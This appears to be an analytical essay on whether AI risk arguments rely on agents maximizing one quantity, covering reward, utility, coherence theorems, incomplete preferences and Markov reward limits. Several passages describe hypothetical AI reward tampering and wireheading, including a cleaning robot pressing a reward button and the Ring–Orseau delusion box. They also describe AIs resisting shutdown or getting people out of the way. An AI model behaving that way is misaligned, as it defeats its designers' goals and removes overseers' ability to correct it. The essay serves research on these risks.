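# The assumption that AI agents maximize a single quantity, and which arguments about AI risk need it

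## Four things that "maximizing a single quantity" can mean

People who study AI risk often reason about an idealized agent that observes its surroundings and always takes the action that maximizes a single quantity. Depending on the argument, that quantity may be the score developers used to train the system, a measure of how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, or the agent's own satisfaction. Some of the field's best-known conclusions come from this picture, including that a capable AI would resist shutdown, gather resources without limit, or tamper with the source of its own score. The standard example is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible.

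Today's AI systems do not obviously maximize a single quantity. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, will write code, console a stranger and refuse a request for a poison recipe, and nobody programmed it with a single quantity to maximize. Philosophers have long disputed whether people maximize one. So it matters how much of the case for AI risk depends on this assumption. That is hard to work out because "maximizes a single quantity" covers at least four different claims, and an argument can start from one and finish with another. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary from machine learning and decision theory.

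### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning is training that adjusts a system's behaviour according to a numerical score, called the reward. The policy is the system viewed as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces these terms with a thermostat that reads the room temperature and can switch a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings widely. Over many rounds, training makes the actions that led to reward more likely, and the policy may settle into a simple rule that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

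In symbols, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The maximizing in this formula is the work of the training procedure, which usually manages it only roughly. The finished thermostat holds one instruction, about temperature, and the reward appears nowhere in it.

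Many training methods also use a value estimate, a quantity that tracks how well things are going or are likely to go, usually by forecasting the reward still to come. A value estimate can be part of the agent and steer its choices, or it can be used only in training. In proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, a separate copy of the language model forecasts at each word how much reward the rest of the answer will bring, and training makes words more likely if they turned out better than forecast. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization, drops that copy and instead compares each answer's score with the average for several answers the model gave to the same question. A model can therefore go through a lot of reinforcement learning without anyone building it a value estimate, though the network might still develop one without anyone planning it.

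### Where reward enters a language model

Language models are trained with reward only late in their development. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text and does little else. Lambert gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar. The next stage, instruction tuning, applies the same next-word training to examples of requests with good responses.

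Developers introduce a score only at this point. In the classic method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. It gives each answer a single number, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that get high numbers. For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward instead. The grader is whatever assigns the score, whether a program, a model or a person.

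Even at this stage the grader's score is rarely the whole of what training maximizes. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the target becomes

reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

with β setting the strength of the pull. The result is a compromise between the score and the habits of pretraining. Reinforcement learning can also be a small part of the total effort. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, Lambert reports 147,000 processor-hours of it, against 2.8 million for pretraining the model underneath; the share has grown since. And some recipes of 2026 train a set of specialists, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then teach one final model to match them all. "Trained with one number" is an idealization for systems like these, though often a serviceable one.

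### Utility

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, the quantity is utility. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses holidays as an example. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and would be equally happy with Bangkok for certain or a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4, since 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. But 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would represent these preferences equally well.

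The traveller wants to go to Cardiff, and nothing in her corresponds to the numbers 3/4 or 4. The encyclopedia entry calls the utility measure "simply a convenient way to represent an ordering", and it warns against the common assumption that the ordering must be selfish. Theorems show that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways has a utility function, but they don't show that the traveller has ever thought about hers.

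Reward and utility are easy to confuse, partly because the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning uses reward both to train the agent and to define success. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx distinguishes reward from utility by treating each reward as evidence about what is valuable, which the agent can weigh against other evidence. Someone who wants a donut less after reading "600 calories" on the label has revised a value without receiving any reward.

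### The four claims

With these terms in hand, the claims that hide behind the phrase are:

1. An observer can describe the agent's choices as maximizing some number.
2. The agent's developers trained it with one number.
3. The agent contains a value estimate that guides its choices.
4. The agent wants that number itself.

In claim 4, an agent "wants" the number if it values the number for its own sake, as a final goal. It shows this by its willingness to take the number without the thing the number was supposed to track. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses a definition of this kind. In its pizza example, a "reward optimizer" reliably picks the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

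Claim 1 is true of everything, because for any fixed policy we can define a score that gives +1 whenever an action matches what the policy would do and −1 whenever it doesn't. The policy then earns the highest possible score. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which also counts as maximizing something. Since the claim fits every possible behaviour, we can't use it to work out what a particular agent wants. The claim is stronger if the score may depend only on how the world turns out, and not on which actions the agent took along the way, but that restriction is an extra assumption and needs its own defence.

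Claim 2 is about an agent's history. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the thermostat's rule earns reward even though reward is not part of the rule. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected animals for spreading their genes but did not produce animals that aim to do so.

The difference between claims 3 and 4 is smaller and easier to miss. An agent can use a number to make its choices without having that number as its goal. For example, a marathon runner may set her pace using a watch that forecasts her finishing time. She wants to finish fast, so a watch rigged to show a fast time would not help her.

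Training with reward might still very often produce agents that want reward, and an internal value estimate might make that even more likely. These are empirical questions, and the answers could differ between training methods. But by these definitions, claim 4 does not follow from the other three, so anyone arguing for it needs separate evidence.

### One scale is not one narrow goal

A common reply to the maximizer picture is that real agents care about many things. As an objection to utility functions, it fails. Suppose an agent has a hundred concerns, and let v₁ to v₁₀₀ measure how well each is going and w₁ to w₁₀₀ say how much each matters. Then

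U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₀₀v₁₀₀

is one number, and an agent that maximizes it has a hundred values and a perfectly good utility function. Defenders of single rewards make the same point. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a paper written against them, quotes their statement that one reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different trade-offs over time.

The general form of that view is the reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Under this hypothesis, everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to be true, without affirming or refuting it outright. The hypothesis is close to claim 1 because it is about how goals can be written down, not about what goals a system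 has after training.

A single scale excludes pairs of concerns that have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to the reward hypothesis for this reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone might rank neither above the other and yet not regard them as equal. One way to find out is to add a small bonus to one side, such as a third person who learns to read. If she had regarded the two as exactly equal, she would now prefer the side with the bonus. If she still has no preference, her ranking has a gap that no single utility function can represent. Such a gap is evidence against a single scale in a way that a long list of values is not.

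A long list of concerns doesn't guarantee balanced behaviour either. Suppose the agent with a hundred concerns has a fixed budget, and each concern improves in strict proportion to the money spent on it. The agent then gets the highest total by spending the whole budget on whichever concern adds the most per dollar, leaving nothing for the other ninety-nine. If each concern instead has diminishing returns, the agent tends to spread its spending. It has the same hundred values on one scale in both cases, so the shape of the function it maximizes determines whether it pursues one concern or many.

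### A cleaning robot

Suppose developers train an office-cleaning robot with a single reward, which adds points for dirt collected and subtracts points for touching a person or running out of power. The trained policy consists only of three rules, which the robot checks in order many times a second. If a person is close, it moves away. Otherwise, if the battery is below 20 percent, it goes to the charger. Otherwise, it cleans.

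Claim 1 is true of this robot because, as in the recipe above, we can give it +1 for every action that matches its rules. A less contrived score also works, putting three concerns on one scale: 100 for moving away from a nearby person, 10 for heading to the charger when the battery is low, and 1 for cleaning. If the robot takes the action with the highest score, it behaves exactly as before. Claim 2 is true because the developers built the robot that way.

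Claim 3 is false. The robot measures distance and charge, but nothing in it tracks how well the cleaning is going or is likely to go. It goes to the charger when its battery reads 15 percent, whether the floor is clean or dirty.

To check claim 4, we could put a button in the corner that adds a million points to the training score. The robot would clean around it, which suggests that it doesn't want a higher training score. If it instead wanted to keep earning the +1 for following its rules, it would have a reason to stop a technician who came to delete the second rule. It would back away from her, which an onlooker might take for self-preservation, but it backs away from everybody, and it would keep sweeping while she rewrote the rule over the wireless network.

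*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) makes much the same point with a robot that fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. Alexander calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", although it looks like a device for ridding the world of blue. It fires at a blue hologram forever and ignores the projector, and it shoots yellow things if it is fitted with a lens that swaps the colours. Adding a module with human-level intelligence doesn't change this behaviour as long as the module has no control over the laser.

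A robot with only three rules would not cope well outside a tidy office, and a more capable one may well need to look ahead. We could replace the rules with a table that gives a forecast of the reward still to come for each position, battery level and state of the floor. The robot would take whichever action leads to the best forecast, which makes claim 3 true. Whether claim 4 is true depends on what happened in training, even when the design and the kind of reward are the same. If the robot only ever earned points by cleaning and avoiding trouble, the table has no high forecast for the button in the corner, and the robot still cleans around it. If it bumped into the button often enough during training, the million points will have raised the forecasts for every spot from which it can reach the button. The robot will then leave the floor dirty and press the button, and so it meets Turner's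 definition of a reward optimizer.

We can sort arguments about AI maximizers in the same way, by asking which of the four claims each argument's premise states and which its conclusion needs. "Developers train AI with reward, so a capable AI will try to seize control of its reward" starts from claim 2 but needs claim 4, and it leaves out the steps between them. "Developers train AI on a score that leaves things out, so the AI will neglect those things" also starts from claim 2. It needs some facts about the score and how strongly training optimizes it, but it doesn't need claim 4, and its conclusion could be true of a robot with three rules.

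## From consistent choices to a utility function

One argument for treating advanced AI as a maximizer doesn't depend on how developers train it. If an agent's choices don't fit any utility function, then in some situations it will give up things it values for nothing in return. A sufficiently capable agent would notice this and correct it, so its choices will come to fit a utility function, whatever it wanted to begin with. Decision theorists had long made similar arguments about rational people, and Omohundro (2008) extended the argument to machines in *The basic AI drives*.

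### Paying to go in circles

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, starts with a system that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. Suppose its preferences are circular, like those of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will keep driving from city to city, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by her own standards. Competitors in a market or in evolution create pressure to fix such flaws, but only the ones they have found. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own code could also look for flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and Omohundro expects it to remove them if that doesn't take too many resources. He also expects it to write its goals down as an explicit utility function, so that later versions of itself will pursue the same goals, and to protect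 that function from changes.

Philosophers call the version with cash a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C, which the agent prefers to A, so it pays $1 and takes C. The trader then offers B in exchange for C, and A in exchange for B, at $1 each. After one round the agent holds A again and is $3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the process. No utility function fits this agent, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself.

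Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic, generalizes the point in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one. In the essay, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so making no trades dominates her strategy. She lost 3 apples because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less.

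Another of Yudkowsky's characters, a hospital administrator named Robert, wants only to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. If moving money between options wouldn't save more lives, his choices fit a price per life. He buys whatever saves a life for less than that price and refuses whatever costs more, apart from complications with options too big for his budget. Robert may find the idea of a price repugnant and never think of one. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and refuses everything above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Yudkowsky concludes only that Robert acts as if he had a price.

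### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem behind these arguments is about choices under uncertainty. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. We can write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

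1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1−p)C is at least as good as pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some p at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.

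*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* illustrates independence with fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails over one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The chocolate is the same either way, so it shouldn't affect the comparison.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine this function except for its zero and unit.

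The proof idea is short when the list of outcomes is finite. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and we use the chance of winning that gamble as the outcome's utility. This is how Bangkok got 3/4 in the holiday example. Independence lets us replace every prize in a lottery with its matching gamble. Each lottery is then equivalent to a single gamble between the best and the worst outcomes, and the chance of winning it is the lottery's expected utility.

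To turn the theorem into a prediction about AI, we need some reason to expect a capable system to satisfy each axiom. Money pumps are meant to provide that reason. The one above exploits cyclic preferences, and another exploits violations of independence. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas but prefers the banana-or-chocolate coin to the apple-or-chocolate coin. If it holds the apple coin, it will pay a cent to exchange it for the banana coin. If the toss then yields chocolate, the agent has wasted a cent. If it yields a banana, the agent pays another cent to swap it for an apple and has wasted two. An agent that foresaw the second trade could refuse the first, so this pump only works on agents that don't look ahead.

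*AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's predictions, accepts that violating the axioms can leave an agent worse off, but argues that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. Omohundro also acknowledges that real agents can only approximate this kind of rationality.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic problem in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Shah applies the +1 recipe, which makes any policy a maximizer, to whole histories of the universe. A history gets 1 point for every step at which the agent follows its policy. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function built this way, and so does an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A".

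The axioms don't exclude these agents. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and if the world is deterministic and we know the agent's whole policy, there are no lotteries to observe. We see the agent bring about one history when it could have brought about others, and we can put that history at the top of a transitive ranking. A trader can't exploit the twitching robot either, since it is hard to name anything that the robot wants and could lose. The robot looks like an expected utility maximizer, but it doesn't seek resources or resist shutdown. So even if we knew that a superintelligent AI would look like an expected utility maximizer, we couldn't predict from this alone that it would do either.

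Shah answers the possible objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent by arguing that a system could have an excellent model of the world and never use it to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from the theorem. He also points out that Omohundro assumes from the start that the system has goals. The worrying behaviour in Omohundro's paper follows from that assumption, not from consistency alone.

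The philosopher Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, thinks this objection conflates the question of which preferences a physical system has with the question of whether those preferences fit a utility function. Someone who pays to go from an apple to an orange to a pear and back to an apple could insist that she likes oranges better than apples at one o'clock, pears better than oranges at two, and apples better than pears at three. Those preferences aren't circular, but they probably aren't what she wants. Carlsmith imagines offering a twitching madman two buttons, one that creates a world in which he twitches in exactly his usual way and one that creates a world in which he is healthy. He wouldn't reliably press the first. He would twitch until he hit one of them by accident, so a utility function made up to fit his twitching doesn't describe what he prefers.

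Carlsmith's distinction keeps the theorem from being trivial, but it requires us to specify what the agent cares about before we look for inconsistencies. Paying for a series of trades that ends where it began is a mistake for an agent that cares about fruit and money, but it may not be for one that cares about sequences of trades. We can't learn from the theorem which of these an AI will care about.

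Grace (2021) instead replies that Shah argues about what consistency logically implies, when the important issue is what it makes more likely. Pressure towards consistency could matter a great deal even if it rules out no behaviour. This seems right for agents that already have aims in the world. A system that earns money through some of its actions and wastes it through others would achieve more of its aims by fixing the conflict, and would then look more like a maximizer with a goal. But a twitching robot is under no such pressure, so the reply works best for AI systems that we have other reasons to think pursue goals.

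### Options that an agent can't rank

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step. People who write about AI risk had often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent who isn't an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley argued that none of the theorems they cited proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, connects undominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. An agent with incomplete preferences can't be an expected utility maximizer, and these theorems don't show that such an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy.

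An agent can choose actions without having complete preferences, because it can pick one of two options without ranking them. Someone who hasn't ranked literacy against longer lives, for example, could still sign a cheque for one of them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by contrast, treats completeness as necessary for an agent to choose actions at all.

Thornley's argument uses three options: a Fabergé egg (A), the same egg minus a dollar (A−), and a long-lost wedding album (B). The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either version of the egg. Suppose it holds A and someone offers B in exchange. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. Someone then offers A− for B. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again. It now holds A− when it could have kept A, so it is a dollar worse off.

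In the money pump with circular preferences, the agent's preferences require it to make every trade. Here they only permit the trades, so the agent can also follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one it turned down earlier. When it trades A for B, the album, it turns down A. A− is worse than A, so under this rule it keeps the album. It doesn't prefer A− to the album, so it can follow the rule without going against its preferences.

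Thornley argues that the rule never forces the agent to act against its own preferences, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses. Suppose the agent has given up A, and the rule now forbids A− and leaves only D, which the agent likes less than A−. By transitivity, D is also worse than A. Every option that lay ahead was therefore worse than A, so an agent that looks ahead wouldn't have given up A. Thornley hopes to use gaps of this kind to design agents that accept being shut down.

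### Replies to Thornley

Some readers objected to Thornley's slogan that there are no coherence theorems, because it is easy to prove one. Suppose an agent can state, for every pair of situations, how much it would pay to move from one to the other. If no round trip ever costs it money, its preferences contain no cycles. This theorem does link losses to inconsistency, but an agent that has a price for every move can already compare every pair of situations. The theorem therefore assumes completeness and does not refute Thornley's main point.

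Another reply is that Thornley's agent will come to look as if its preferences are complete. Once it has given up A for B, it refuses A−, as if it preferred B. After enough choices, an observer might describe all its behaviour with a single ranking. But the ranking would depend on the order in which the offers arrived, so the observer couldn't have used it to predict the agent's choices beforehand.

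*Let’s look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up essay, makes the disputed claim precise and shows that it can fail even when the agent can rank every outcome. In its counterexample, someone has secretly chosen a whole number. You may refuse to play and get nothing. Or you may pick a number yourself, by pressing a button as many times as you like, and then you win unless your number matches the secret one. No strategy dominates refusing, because whichever number you pick, it could be the losing one. Yet no expected utility maximizer would refuse. Whatever probabilities you assign to the infinitely many numbers, some of them must be as close to zero as you like. If winning is worth a, losing costs b, and your number has probability p of matching, playing is worth

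(1 − p)a − pb

which is positive when p is small enough. So refusing is neither dominated nor the choice of any expected utility maximizer. For games that last a single turn, the essay's author says that the claim does hold, by the complete class theorem.

This game has limited implications. Gaps in an agent's preferences can make it very hard to show that the agent made a mistake, yet still leave it with less than it could have had. One commenter on the essay notes that an agent that turns down every good bet because it might lose seems to be doing something wrong, even if no other strategy dominates its own. Another describes a woman who applies Thornley's rule to her suitors. She turns down the first, finds all the later ones worse, refuses them too, and ends up alone. If she can't compare being alone with being married, no strategy dominates hers. Thornley's guarantee also assumes that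 the agent can foresee the offers, which agents in the real world usually can't.

A capable AI also might not remove every way of exploiting it. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that avoiding exploitation doesn't imply maximizing expected utility, partly because behaving like a maximizer has its own drawbacks. A money pump needs a trader who knows the agent's preferences and can make the right offers in the right order. If the agent is unlikely to meet one, and checking all its preferences against each other would take a lot of computation, it may do better by its own standards to leave some inconsistencies in place. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he thinks humans may not be able to spot the remaining inconsistencies in a much more powerful mind, so it will look consistent to us. A utility function would then be a good description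 from our point of view, though Shah's question of what the utility function is about would still apply.

### Committees and weighted sums

Incomplete preferences that don't fit one utility function may still fit several. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) describes a line of work that represents consistent but incomplete preferences with a set of expected utilities, with gaps where those utilities rank options differently. In 2019 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth suggested thinking of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any trade that would leave it worse off.

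We can turn the agent with the egg and the album into a committee of two, a collector and a sentimentalist. These numbers exaggerate the importance of a dollar to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | Egg (A) | Egg minus a dollar (A−) | Album (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sentimentalist | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Both members prefer A to A−, so the committee does too. They disagree about the album, B, so the committee has no preference between it and either egg. If the committee holds A, the collector vetoes swapping it for B. The committee therefore never goes from A to A− by way of B, even without Thornley's rule.

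Wentworth withdrew the proposal in a 2023 essay with David Lorell, arguing that members of such a committee could often gain by making deals in advance. Suppose a dealer will toss a coin and then offer one of two trades. If the coin lands heads, the trade on offer is one where the collector gains 3 units of utility and the sentimentalist loses 1. If it lands tails, the sentimentalist gains 3 and the collector loses 1. If both members keep their vetoes, the committee refuses either trade and nobody gains. If they give up their vetoes before the toss, each can expect to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. Both want that deal, and once it binds them, the committee acts as if it were maximizing the sum of their utilities.

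How widely this applies depends on whether the agent can bind itself and whether its parts bargain. An agent can have gaps in its ranking without having parts that negotiate. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues side with the critics of utility theory. They draw on Thornley and Bales, and on Sami Petersen, whose 2023 choice rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. They think developers could build tool-like AI systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't add up to an overall utility function.

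Suppose, though, that the committee does satisfy all four axioms. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 then determines the form of its utility function. Harsanyi was thinking about societies and their citizens. The members must each satisfy the axioms, everyone must use the same probabilities, and the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

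U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

If the group also prefers any change that makes some members better off and none worse off, the weights can all be positive.

The group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, so its utility for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Because the group and its members all maximize expected utility, each one's utility for a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries is exactly halfway between its utilities for the two. Other mixtures work the same way, in proportion to their odds. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because no other function of those utilities has this property.

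Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. If the collector gets weight w and the sentimentalist 1 − w, the egg scores 1 + 2w, the egg minus a dollar 2w, and the album 3 − 3w. The album ranks first if w is below 2/5, between the egg and the egg minus a dollar if w is between 2/5 and 3/5, and last if w is above 3/5. Apart from exact ties, every weight closes the gap in one of these three ways, and the members' preferences give no reason to choose one over another.

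The theorem also can't show that a committee must become a maximizer, because it assumes that the committee already satisfies the axioms, including completeness. Independence is also open to dispute. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a group might care about fairness. If two equally deserving people want a prize that can't be divided, the group may be indifferent about who gets it and still prefer to toss a coin. Independence rules out that preference, since it requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as either. So Harsanyi's result gives a committee reason to become a maximizer only if the committee already has some reason to have complete preferences and to ignore this kind of fairness. Whether the drives that an AI system learns in training would merge in this way is a separate empirical question.

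### Can every goal be written as a reward?

Utility in these theorems can depend on an entire history, whereas reward in reinforcement learning is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the current situation and action. The reward hypothesis, which treats all goals as the maximization of summed reward, therefore does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks a designer can't convey to a learning agent through Markov rewards. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. No Markov reward makes always-north, always-south, always-east and always-west all better than every other policy.

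One of their smaller examples is easy to check if we adapt it to a robot that walks through two rooms, each with a switch, and should press exactly one switch. Let x be the extra reward for pressing the first switch instead of leaving it alone, and y the same for the second. Pressing only the first must beat pressing neither, so x must be positive. Pressing only the second must beat pressing both, so y must be greater than x + y, which makes x negative. Since x can't be both positive and negative, no Markov reward works here. The value of pressing one switch depends on what the robot does with the other, and a Markov reward can't take that into account.

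Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many tiny worlds, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every world, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also gave an efficient procedure that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists. Even when a task has a matching reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

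If the reward may depend on the whole history, the problem goes away. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out, we can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The rewards add up to the total utility, and the four axioms are enough. But computing such a reward generally takes a complete memory of the past. For a Markov reward, Bowling and the paper's other authors proved that preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom. In terms of utility, it requires that for any step t and any two futures A and B,

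u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. Something that happens now may shrink the difference between two futures, or wipe it out, but it may not reverse their order. The robot with the switches breaks this rule. If it has pressed the first switch, it should leave the second alone, and if it hasn't, it should press it. Giving the robot a record of which switches it has pressed solves the problem, because the reward can then depend on the record.

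Even these five axioms don't guarantee the standard set-up with one fixed discount, because γ can change from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a similar result and concludes that some preferences need a multiplier signal alongside the reward.

Better records can't make every goal satisfy the axioms. Suppose a courier company wants as many deliveries as possible, as long as its robot causes no more than one scratch a day on average. Driving slowly gives 4 deliveries a day and no scratches, and driving fast gives 10 deliveries and 2 scratches. The company prefers slow, because fast breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides each morning whether the robot goes out. Driving fast now averages 5 deliveries and 1 scratch a day, which is within the limit, and driving slowly averages only 2 deliveries, so the company prefers fast. Mixing both options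 with the same alternative, staying in, has reversed the company's preference. This violates the independence axiom, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents the company's goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses an example with this structure to show that maximizing one quantity under a limit on the average of another can break the axioms.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a simple reward can express three kinds of task. These are tasks with several objectives, tasks that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An instruction to explore a building while always being able to return to the entrance is a modal task. Results like these show limits on what designers can ask for with a simple reward, but they don't establish what an agent will want after training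 with one.

### From the utility function back to the agent

The consistency argument can support a version of claim 1, that an observer can describe the agent's choices as maximizing some number, which rules out some behaviour. If an agent cares about outcomes, can compare all of them, and loses enough through inconsistency to make fixing it worthwhile, its choices should come close to maximizing expected utility over those outcomes. This excludes plenty of behaviour, including paying for a series of trades that leaves the agent where it started. But the argument has to assume that the agent cares about outcomes and can compare them, and we need to test how closely a particular AI system fits that description.

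Consistent choices don't establish claim 2, that developers trained the system with one number, because that claim is about the system's history. They don't establish claim 3 either, which requires a value estimate inside the agent that guides its choices. Without a price or a running total in his head, Robert can rearrange his budget until he sees no way to save another life. Omohundro predicts that AI systems will give themselves explicit utility functions, but his prediction also assumes that the system can rewrite itself and wants its later versions to keep its goals.

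Even an explicit utility function wouldn't establish claim 4, that the agent wants the number itself. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot has an internal register that counts the games it has won. If its utility function is the value of that register, it can stop playing and increase the count directly, but a false count is no use to a robot whose utility function is about winning actual games. Both robots are consistent maximizers, and the theorems apply equally to each.

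## From a reward signal to an agent that wants reward

Omohundro's two chess robots both choose consistently, but one wants to win games and the other wants a high count in its register. People have long worried that reinforcement learning will produce agents that want the reward itself. Such an agent would wirehead, meaning it would act directly on the source of its reward instead of doing what its designers wanted to encourage. The name refers to a wire that delivers pleasure straight to the brain. Because people might notice and cut off the reward, the agent would have a reason to get them out of the way.

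The worry is that an agent developers trained with one number (claim 2) will want that number (claim 4). Some of the best-known arguments start with an agent that already wants reward, so they leave out how training would produce one.

### Agents that want reward by design

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies what an ideal agent would do if it could tamper with its own inputs. The agent is a version of AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner that no real computer could run. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations.

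Ring and Orseau then add a "delusion box", which alters observations on their way to the agent according to a program that the agent chooses. The agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability P, and that without using the box it would earn r̄ per step on average. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Not trying it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if we generously assume a perfect reward of 1 whenever there is no box. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, once

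P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If ordinary work earns 0.5, the agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it earns 0.9, the agent needs to be about 91 percent sure.

An agent whose goal refers only to its observations, such as "see the finish line", would also use the box, and so would an agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly. Of the four designs that Ring and Orseau compare, only an agent that seeks knowledge about its environment has a reason to avoid the box, because the box gives it no information about the world outside.

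Self-delusion sounds more dangerous if the environment can also change the agent's code. Once the box delivers a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can lose reward only if something interferes with the agent itself. Ring and Orseau argue that in a simplified case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. They call their results "arguments" where they lack rigorous proofs, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also notes that the arguments about the delusion box aren't complete proofs. Still, it is hard to dispute that an agent that maximizes a number in its inputs will set that number itself if it can. *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, records that Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would take control of its reward channel.

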